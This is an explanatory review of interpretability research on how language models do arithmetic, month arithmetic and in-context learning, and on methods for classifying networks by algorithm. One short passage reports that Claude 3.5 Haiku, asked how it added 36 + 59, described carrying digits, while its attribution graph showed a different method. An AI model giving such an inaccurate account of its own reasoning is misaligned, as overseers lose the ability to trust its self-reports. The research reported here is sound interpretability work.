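*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were short, such as "226 − 68 =", and covered all four basic operations. Every number in them was a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, this circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer.

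About 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) in those MLPs were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of input numbers, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one input, such as whether the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons are active, and each adds a little to the logit of 158. The team called this a "bag of heuristics" because no single neuron works out the answer and the rules apply in no particular order.

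The researchers listed the types of rule by hand and had a program match neurons to them. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. That figure is less impressive because the researchers drew up the list after looking at the neurons and counted an overlap of 60 per cent as a match.

The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts where that type's rule applied, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero.

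This account doesn't explain why so many small contributions favour exactly the right number, and the model's mistakes show this gap. If the model failed because too few rules applied, the sums it got wrong should have had fewer relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but on average they had more. Those neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker, but that difference is little help in predicting which sums will fail.

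### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how a model represents a single number. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

In GPT-J, the activations for different numbers contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a component that grew steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and here four circles share one line. Each number *a* therefore has nine coordinates: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods.

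To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched the fitted helix into the model in place of its real activations for the first number. At the best layer, the helix raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for the nine strongest principal components. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

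They proposed that the models add by running the Clock on all the circles at once. For 36 + 59, the angles on the period-10 circle are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so the circles with shorter periods help tell them apart.

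In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly match a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses the Clock's trigonometric identities, but the Pizza also starts with numbers on circles and ends with scores for the sum. They therefore have good evidence that the model represents numbers as helices, but only weak evidence that it uses the Clock. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well, and they think that model probably uses a modified algorithm.

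The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Failing to carry doesn't seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. The model may instead make these errors because answers 10 apart get similar scores. If all four circles counted equally in the Clock's scoring formula, the right answer to 36 + 59, which is 95, would score 4. The answer 85 would score 3.81, because it has the same position as 95 on every circle except the one with the longest period, while 94 would score only 1.12.

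### A rough sum and a last digit

The Anthropic team that introduced attribution graphs used one to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. The model used two parallel paths. One led from features for numbers roughly the size of 36 and 59 to a feature for sums near 92. The other led from a feature for last digits of 6 and 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the two paths together give 95 as long as the rough sum is less than 5 away from it.

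The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model could predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that answer contained the same two paths as before, so the reply described the method taught in school rather than the one the model had used.

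The team plotted the features' activity on 10,000 sums but traced only one sum in detail. That trace doesn't show how often the rough path is accurate enough, or how the model detects that a citation calls for addition. The graph also leaves out what determines which information attention copies.

### The natural guess about months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the circle of months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and found groups in which the days of the week and the months lay in order around a circle. They also asked models questions such as what month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 right, and Mistral 7B got 125.

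They also tested the circle by intervening on it. At the token for the starting month, they moved the model's activation to another month's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other month. The circle therefore carries the starting month into the calculation. Small networks trained on modular addition also use circles, so a Clock with twelve steps was the obvious hypothesis.

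Feucht and colleagues' accuracy figures count against that hypothesis. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about shifts of 1 to 24 months. Counting January as 1, the model was always right when the starting month and the shift added up to 12 or less, but only 55 per cent right when they added up to more. If the model added months by moving around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

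### Distributed alignment search

To find where the model combines the month and the shift, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, or DAS. In an ordinary causal abstraction test, the researcher has to say which internal values hold each variable of the proposed program. DAS learns this by optimisation, which helps when a network spreads a variable over many neurons. It works like this:

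1. Choose a variable, such as the starting month, and a place in the network to look for it.
2. Take two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April", and use the program to predict what a swap should do. If only the starting month moves from the first prompt to the second, the answer should become December, two months after October.
3. Look for a few directions in the activations such that swapping only the part along those directions produces the predicted answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
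4. Measure how often the swap works on new pairs of prompts.

If h₁ is the activation from the first prompt and h₂ the one from the second, the swap replaces h₂ with

h₂ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₂),

where the columns of R are the learned directions. Feucht and colleagues allowed at most 16 directions out of 4,096. They trained on 3,584 pairs and tested on 512, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Because a swap can only move activations along a few straight directions, DAS has much less freedom than the complicated matching rules that can fit a program to a random network.

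They ran DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain addition. In all four, the important change came at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18. The table gives the percentage of swaps that worked:

| Variable swapped | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, before the MLP | 93.4 | 98.7 | 94.0 | 61.7 |
| Amount added, before the MLP | 97.5 | 98.5 | 95.6 | 63.8 |
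| Answer, after the MLP | 85.2 | 98.3 | 94.3 | 96.6 |

Swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often after the MLP, so the model had largely combined the two inputs by then. The lower figures for plain addition suggest that the model begins combining the inputs earlier in that task.

These swaps can't show how the model combines the inputs, because a 12-step Clock and a sum followed by a conversion give the same month. But plain addition, which has no cycle, showed a similar pattern, so the team suspected that all four tasks share a mechanism.

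### Where the circle is missing

If the model rotated around the circle of months, the answer should appear on that circle once the MLP has combined the inputs. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle with a probe like the one Engels and colleagues had used. They found a circle at the token for the starting month throughout the layers. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

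This is suggestive, but the probe covered only the five strongest principal components. A fainter circle could have escaped it.

### Swapping sums and months

The best evidence comes from swaps between different tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, along the directions that DAS had found for the two tasks' answers. If the model represents months as numbers at this point, the answer should become February whatever the question was. At layer 18, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

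Swaps in the other direction are a stronger test of the Clock. The team copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, and the model tended to output 14. Across months, it gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The swap never made it output a month. When two questions had the same month as the answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, the model output different numbers. A 12-step Clock would have put 3 and 15 in the same position and lost the difference.

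The swaps also produced the right sum for 63 per cent of the questions about months that the model got wrong. One such question asked for the month twenty months after October, where the right sum is 30. In many of these questions, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does this conversion, so their account leaves out the step where many of the mistakes arise.

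The team also hasn't fully explained the answers that were 100 too high. It suggests that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because those questions never require it.

The results for weekdays are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into addition prompts, the outputs were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they do not claim to understand how the model numbers weekdays.

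### Circles with other periods

The model does use circles to add months, but the circles have periods suited to ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the cosine and sine of the answer for every period up to 150. The probes worked best for periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the team applied the same probes to questions about months at layer 18, they again found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

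Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where much of the team works, goes through the example of 6 + 8. Each circle has its own small sum:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Together, these circles determine only the last digit of the sum. They can't distinguish 14, which means February, from 4, which means April. The swaps imply that the model does distinguish them, so something else must represent the tens. Circles with longer periods could do this, but in questions about months, only circles with periods up to 10 overlapped significantly with the directions that DAS had found.

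Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer by moving the activations to the positions for a chosen number. For "four months after March", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change July to June. On average this worked, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". The test shows that these directions can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at their normal strength. The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they use activations that the model produced. Goodfire describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete".

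### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues scored each neuron in the layer 18 MLP from 0 to 1 by how much its output overlapped with the DAS directions for the answer. With a cut-off of 0.4, chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons for plain addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. These included all 16 neurons they found for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours.

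They then set these neurons to zero, or set all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero. For the cyclic tasks, the accuracies below are for shifts of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

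The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks. But without them the model still did much better than guessing, so other parts of it must contribute too. When only the 28 remained, most of the new mistakes in plain addition came from sums of two large numbers, and the team thinks it may have missed neurons with long periods.

Each neuron works with one period. In this type of MLP, a neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In one period-5 neuron, the first value is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron is therefore active for an input such as "six hours after 15:00". It adds a vector in one direction on the period-5 circle, five other neurons add vectors in their own directions, and the sum points roughly at the right remainder.

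When the model adds hours, 17 of the 28 neurons separate the two inputs in this way. The Clock relies on this kind of multiplication, so these neurons may perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the products follow the Clock's identities. For plain sums, both readings respond to both inputs.

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected if the period-2 circle separates adjacent numbers.

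### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so different models can't fully explain their disagreement. Much of it comes from describing the computation at different levels. Someone who catalogues neurons will see that the period-5 neuron above follows a narrow rule. If the hour is a multiple of 5 and the shift leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, the neuron favours answers that also leave a remainder of 1. Someone who studies the activations will instead see a circle on which this neuron is one of six arrows.

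The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this account. The last-digit path has the same role as the period-10 circle, and the rough path has the same role as the straight line and the period-100 circle. The Anthropic team made a similar comparison, describing its features as high- and low-precision versions of the helix method.

The accounts differ on how much the circles explain. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance those neurons gave it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, which waves describe poorly. Both results support Nikankin and colleagues' argument that Fourier features are only part of a more complex mechanism. But an unordered bag of rules describes the months task poorly, because the model computes a sum in one layer and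 converts it several layers later.

Some of the differences between models are probably real. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that several strategies work for adding single-token numbers, and that the representation a model learns depends partly on chance and on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Feucht and colleagues examined one model and don't assume that others handle months the same way.

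### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

If an algorithm is any sequence of steps that turns an input into an output, every network runs one, and a bag of heuristics counts as one. Nikankin and colleagues use the word more narrowly, contrasting a bag of heuristics with a robust, general procedure such as column addition, which works for numbers of any length. By that standard, none of the three accounts describes an algorithm, because each covers only numbers that fit in one token.

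A more useful test is whether the description explains why the parts together give the right answer. The two-path description of Claude 3.5 Haiku passes this test, at least for a single sum. Each path is only a partial rule, but if the last digit is right and the rough sum is within 5, the answer must be right. The bag of heuristics doesn't yet pass, because nobody has shown that the rules always favour the right number or identified the sums for which they don't. Further work could do this, so the word "heuristic" may reflect gaps in the explanation as much as how the network adds.

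The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models often produce answers through groups of parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. A model can therefore use a sound procedure and still give a wrong answer. For example, Llama computed the sum 30 for twenty months after October, but a test of its answers alone would have recorded only the failure.

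### What the circle of months showed

Engels and colleagues showed by intervention that models use the circle of months, but the circle still led to the wrong guess about the algorithm. A structure in a representation shows what information the model has and how it is arranged, but not which computation uses it. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

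Someone who searches with a template therefore needs an experiment in which a rival algorithm would give a different result. Here the rival was ordinary addition, and the decisive experiment tested whether 3 and 15 were still distinct. Feucht and colleagues could run it because they had included plain sums alongside the cyclic tasks.

Goodfire writes that the team would not have discovered the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers with Fourier features. Both the algorithm they expected and the one they found were already familiar. A model that handled months in a way nobody had thought of would have been much harder to explain.

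## Classifying networks by algorithm without explaining each one

If researchers could sort networks by algorithm before understanding them, they would only have to explain one network from each group, and they could spot groups that matched no known algorithm. The measures that separate the Clock from the Pizza can sort thousands of networks, but Zhong and colleagues designed them after working out both algorithms. Betti numbers can be used without first working out the algorithms, but they sort networks by the shapes of their representations, and different algorithms can produce the same shape.

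Two other methods are less specific to a single task. One compares a network's outputs with those of several candidate procedures. The other compares the internal values of two networks and uses no candidates.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* by training two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain produces symbols at random, with probabilities that depend only on the latest symbol. They generated between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols and its own table of probabilities. Every training sequence came from one of these chains, and the network had to predict each next symbol with no label identifying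 the chain.

Park and colleagues wrote down four procedures for doing this. Each counts either single symbols (unigrams) or pairs of neighbouring symbols (bigrams). It then either predicts directly from the counts or uses them to estimate which training chains probably produced the sequence. The team calls the first approach inference and the second retrieval.

Suppose there are just two symbols and two training chains. One chain switches symbol 90 per cent of the time, and the other repeats its symbol 90 per cent of the time. After the sequence A B A B A B A, the four procedures disagree about what comes next:

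| Procedure | Reasoning | Chance of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Three of the seven symbols were B | 43% |
| Bigram inference | B followed A all three times | 80% |
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains use A and B equally often, so either is possible | 50% |
| Bigram retrieval | The sequence almost certainly came from the switching chain | 90% |

Bigram inference stops at 80 per cent because it adds one imaginary observation of each possible pair, which gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2).

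Two tests show which procedure a network resembles. Shuffling the sequence keeps the symbol counts but breaks up adjacent pairs, so it mainly affects networks that use bigrams. Park and colleagues tested for retrieval by giving the network a sequence from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random ones. They used the two tests to divide the training settings into four regions, or algorithmic phases. Networks used retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many.

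Park and colleagues also fitted each network's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four procedures. In a run with 64 chains, the weights moved from unigram inference to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 training steps, slowly towards bigram retrieval. Bigram retrieval is better on the training chains but worse on new ones, so the network's predictions for new chains got worse as training continued. The weights predicted this decline even though the team had fitted them only on sequences from the training chains. This is the best evidence that the four procedures describe something real about the networks.

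The boundaries between phases depend on the network's design and the data. A network with embeddings four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. With two symbols instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went on to predict where such boundaries fall. They studied three other tasks, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn, and considered only two procedures. One memorises the training tasks, and the other generalises to any task from the same source. The log-odds of memorising over generalising are

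η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising procedure's loss is. ΔK is its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data for each procedure. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network generalises. Later, the advantage in loss can outweigh the complexity term, and the network starts to memorise. Without using the networks' weights, the method predicted their outputs closely in all three tasks with only three fitted numbers (α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK). In linear regression, for example, the average R² was 0.97.

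### Limits of a list of candidates

Park and colleagues define an algorithmic phase as a range of settings in which a predefined algorithm explains the network's behaviour, so the four procedures are templates. A fifth procedure would produce a poor fit only if its outputs differed from every weighted average of the four. The team claims only that there are "at least" four.

Wurgaft and colleagues produce candidates more systematically. Each of their two procedures is the best possible predictor under one assumption about where the tasks come from. But deriving such predictors requires knowing exactly how the data was generated, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Even in their own tasks, the two procedures weren't enough to describe networks at the very start of training, when a network may do something simpler, such as always giving the average answer.

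The phases also group networks by their outputs. Two networks could match the predictions of bigram inference while counting pairs in different ways, and this method would put them in the same phase. Park and colleagues have preliminary evidence from inside the networks that they could reconstruct the training chains' probability tables from MLP neurons during bigram retrieval, but not during bigram inference. This supports the distinction between retrieval and inference, but it doesn't show the steps of either.

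### Comparing two networks without candidates

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without describing the algorithm. They call a network an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm correctly describes it, and they consider two algorithms equivalent if and only if they have the same implementations.

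Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They find parts of a network that don't affect the behaviour in question and overwrite or remove them. The resulting variant should still run the same algorithm, because only irrelevant parts have changed.

Their procedure, Congruity, compares such variants:

1. Set a running total s to zero.
2. Make two variants of network 1 and two of network 2.
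3. Take one variant of network 1. If its internal values are at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of a variant of network 2, add 1 to s.
4. Do the same for a variant of network 2, comparing its sibling with a variant of network 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 n times, then return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks run the same algorithm, a sibling should be closer about half the time. Steps 3 and 4 then add about 1 per round between them, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If the algorithms differ, the sibling should always be closer, which makes s/n equal to 2 and the score 0. If the sibling is closer 80 per cent of the time in both directions, s/n is 1.6 and the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that the comparison distinguishes the networks no better than chance.

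The formula can miss a difference between two sets of variants because it adds the two directions together. Suppose the variants of network 1 are nearly identical, while those of network 2 are scattered widely around them. A variant of network 1 will always be closest to its sibling, but a variant of network 2 may nearly always be closer to network 1 than to its sibling. Each round then adds about 1 + 0, and the score is close to 1 even though the two sets are clearly different. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the difference. Sun and Toneva's analysis lists widely scattered variants as one of two situations where the comparison can fail.

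### Six programs for recognising permutations

To test the method where they knew the right answer, Sun and Toneva used the simple task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs that do this. Four sort the list first. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate, because a repeated number would put two odd or two even numbers side by side. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal. For example, the list 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, so it fails.

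Sun and Toneva converted each program into a transformer. They then trained 100 variants of each, with different sizes and weights, using a method that forces a network to keep the program's internal variables. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate.

Variants of the same program had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between them and the other two. The 0.43 seems to include each program's comparison with itself. If those scores were close to 1, the average between different sorting programs would be only about 0.24. That is still well above 0.01, so the score reflects broad similarity as well as exact equivalence, which would be useful for grouping networks into families.

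### The indirect-object task

The other main test used ordinary language models on indirect-object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with Mary, the indirect object, and not John, the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of such prompts right.

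Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Name mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's name. The team judged the circuit by its faithfulness (whether it reproduces the model's behaviour), completeness (whether it leaves out anything that contributes) and minimality (whether it includes anything unnecessary). All three measures supported the explanation but showed gaps in it.

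Later teams found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, while the Pythia models, another family of language models, share a different one. Sun and Toneva could therefore check their results against published findings. They made ten variants of each model and compared their internal values on 200 sentences. The average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families were more similar than the rest, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

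These scores agree with the earlier findings, but they may have a simpler explanation. Models in the same family have similar designs and training data, which could make their internal values similar whatever algorithm they use. A harder test would compare models from the same family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

If the method is reliable, it could save a lot of work. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could learn how Pythia-2.8B does this task by studying Pythia-160M, which is about 17 times smaller.

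Sun and Toneva also tried to reduce a complex task to a simpler one by comparing GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text with its ability to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and about average for articles and prepositions. They had expected this because predicting the end of a sentence depends heavily on grammar. The result is only suggestive, because they chose the groups of tokens by intuition and the same model did both tasks.

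### What Congruity assumes

Congruity doesn't require a minimal circuit, but someone must still identify parts that are irrelevant to the behaviour. In the indirect-object test, these were the attention heads outside the published circuits. For an unstudied behaviour, researchers would have to score each part themselves, which Sun and Toneva say is quick. But because of redundancy, removing several parts together may affect the behaviour even if removing any one of them doesn't.

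How researchers overwrite the irrelevant parts also determines how fine-grained the comparison is. The more the changes make the variants differ from one another, the more networks will count as equivalent. If the changes are tiny, almost any other network will look different. In the indirect-object test, each variant was the original model with its unused heads overwritten by their outputs for a sentence with the names swapped. These variants differed much less than those in the permutation test, which had different sizes and weights, so the scores from the two tests are hard to compare.

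Sun and Toneva prove that classifying networks by algorithm requires choosing a level of description. The most abstract description of any network has a single step, from input to output, and two networks that compute the same function share this description. If every level were allowed, all such networks would therefore count as running the same algorithm. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza was also about which level to use.

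Congruity also depends on its distance measure, which is based on how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal values into the other's. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this measure may work poorly for representations that lie on complicated curved surfaces. Similar representations are weak evidence of a shared algorithm, as the circle of months showed.

The mathematical guarantees have a similar limit. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two algorithms is at most the sum of

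- how widely the implementations of each algorithm vary
- the distance between the two networks' representations
- several error terms.

If an algorithm has many very different implementations, this limit is large, and similar representations guarantee little. Very different representations are more informative, because they imply different algorithms as long as the networks' outputs are similar and small changes to a circuit cause only small changes to its representations.

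Even a reliable score wouldn't reveal what the shared algorithm is. Sun and Toneva also haven't shown that the method can discover an unfamiliar class, because their main tests used programs they had written or circuits others had already described. The modular addition networks that Zhong and colleagues left unclassified would be a natural next test.

### More than one correct explanation

Both methods are easier to interpret if each network runs one definite algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result that undermines this assumption. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that several algorithms could pass the causal abstraction test perfectly, and that a single algorithm could match several different parts of the same network.

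A network with two hidden units is enough to show how two algorithms can both pass. Let a and b each be 0 or 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- output = 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is more than ½, and 0 otherwise

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. On a logical reading, h₁ represents whether at least one input is 1, h₂ represents whether both are, and the output is 1 if the first is true and the second is false. On a counting reading, the two units together represent the number of ones, and the output is 1 if that number is 1.

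Whenever either reading predicts the result of a swap, the prediction is correct. If we copy h₁ from a run on 1 and 1 into a run on 1 and 0, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the output is still 1. The logical reading predicts this because at least one input was 1 in both runs. If we copy both units together, the output matches the copied count, as the counting reading predicts. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the network "really" counts or does logic.

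Sun and Toneva give a more extreme example. If two networks always give the same outputs, we can run them side by side and average their results. The combined network implements both networks' algorithms, so it belongs in two classes at once.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even when a good circuit exists, finding it may take too much computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved how hard various circuit searches are in an MLP. They treat each neuron as a separate part and call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network. An MLP with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of neurons, too many to check one by one. They ask whether a cleverer method could always avoid this exhaustive search.

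For many searches, the answer is almost certainly no. These are some of their results for a network's behaviour on a single input:

| Search | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits below a given size | Hard |
| Check that removing any few neurons from a set changes nothing | Hard, but feasible if the set is small |
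| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Easy |
| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not another | Easy |

"Hard" here means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and that an efficient one would contradict what most computer scientists believe. Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even in networks with few layers. Finding a circuit that is only close to the smallest size is also hard.

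Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is harder still. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but even checking it on all inputs is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match the full model on test data and fail elsewhere. The counting result also makes non-uniqueness harder to deal with, because it means no efficient general method can count a network's rival circuits.

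Researchers can easily find a sufficient circuit if they accept that it may contain superfluous neurons. They can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The set just before that point is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is essential to it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automatic method, which similarly removes parts one by one, gives useful results because it solves this easier problem. This would also explain why it often finds circuits with unnecessary parts, and why its results vary so much between tasks.

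These are worst-case results, so they don't prove that the networks people train are hard to analyze. Trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Still, they argue that their findings "should not paralyze" the field. They show that several of the hard searches over single inputs can be translated into satisfiability problems, which existing software often handles well in practice.

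Classification may avoid some of the work because it doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Congruity, for instance, only requires finding enough irrelevant parts to make variants.

### Adding criteria or accepting several answers

One response to non-uniqueness is to require an explanation to meet additional criteria, as Wang and colleagues did with their three. Extra criteria can rule out many candidates, but they may not leave exactly one, and they can increase the computation needed for the search. For example, finding the smallest circuit is one of the problems Adolfi and colleagues proved hard.

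We may also not need to choose between explanations. If an explanation only has to predict what a network will do, or how to change it, several can be good enough, though some may be more informative than others. In the two-unit network, the logical reading predicts what happens when we copy either unit alone, while the counting reading only predicts what happens when we copy both. The logical reading is therefore more useful for intervening on single units.

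Sun and Toneva respond by comparing whole sets of implementations. Two descriptions that differ only in wording then count as one, because the same networks fit both. This removes some of the ambiguity, but the classes still depend on the level of detail someone chooses.

A classification is most useful if it predicts something that researchers didn't use to make it. Park and colleagues' method does this, since weights fitted on familiar chains predicted how well the networks would do on new ones. Sun and Toneva haven't yet tested whether networks with a high congruity score also make similar mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

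## What large models would require

Even with a good way to sort networks by algorithm, researchers must still choose which task to study, and a commercial language model does more tasks than anyone could list. To search such a model systematically, they would need parts they can interpret, enough labour to explain those parts, tests that catch wrong explanations, and a way to tell what they have missed. In 2026 some researchers became much more hopeful about finding such parts, but by then Google DeepMind had stopped aiming to explain whole models, and Anthropic was moving in the same direction.

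### Parts to read

Most recent work on large models starts from sparse autoencoders or similar dictionaries of features, which reproduce a model's activations with some error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this error "shows no signs of going away". Researchers could miss an unfamiliar algorithm if it lies in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

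The model's own neurons don't have this problem, but most researchers had given up on interpreting them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too early. Much of the early pessimism came from polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, a single neuron in an image model was active for cats' faces and also for car fronts. Two results from 2023 suggested that neurons in language models were even harder to interpret. Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

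The usual explanation for uninterpretable neurons was superposition, caused by a shortage of neurons. Cammarata helped establish this view but now thinks it was wrong about InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first studied circuits. When he first examined its last layer, he found almost no interpretable neurons. He has since retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret if the same number of neurons is enough to avoid the problem.

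He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, we would expect neurons in the small networks to respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

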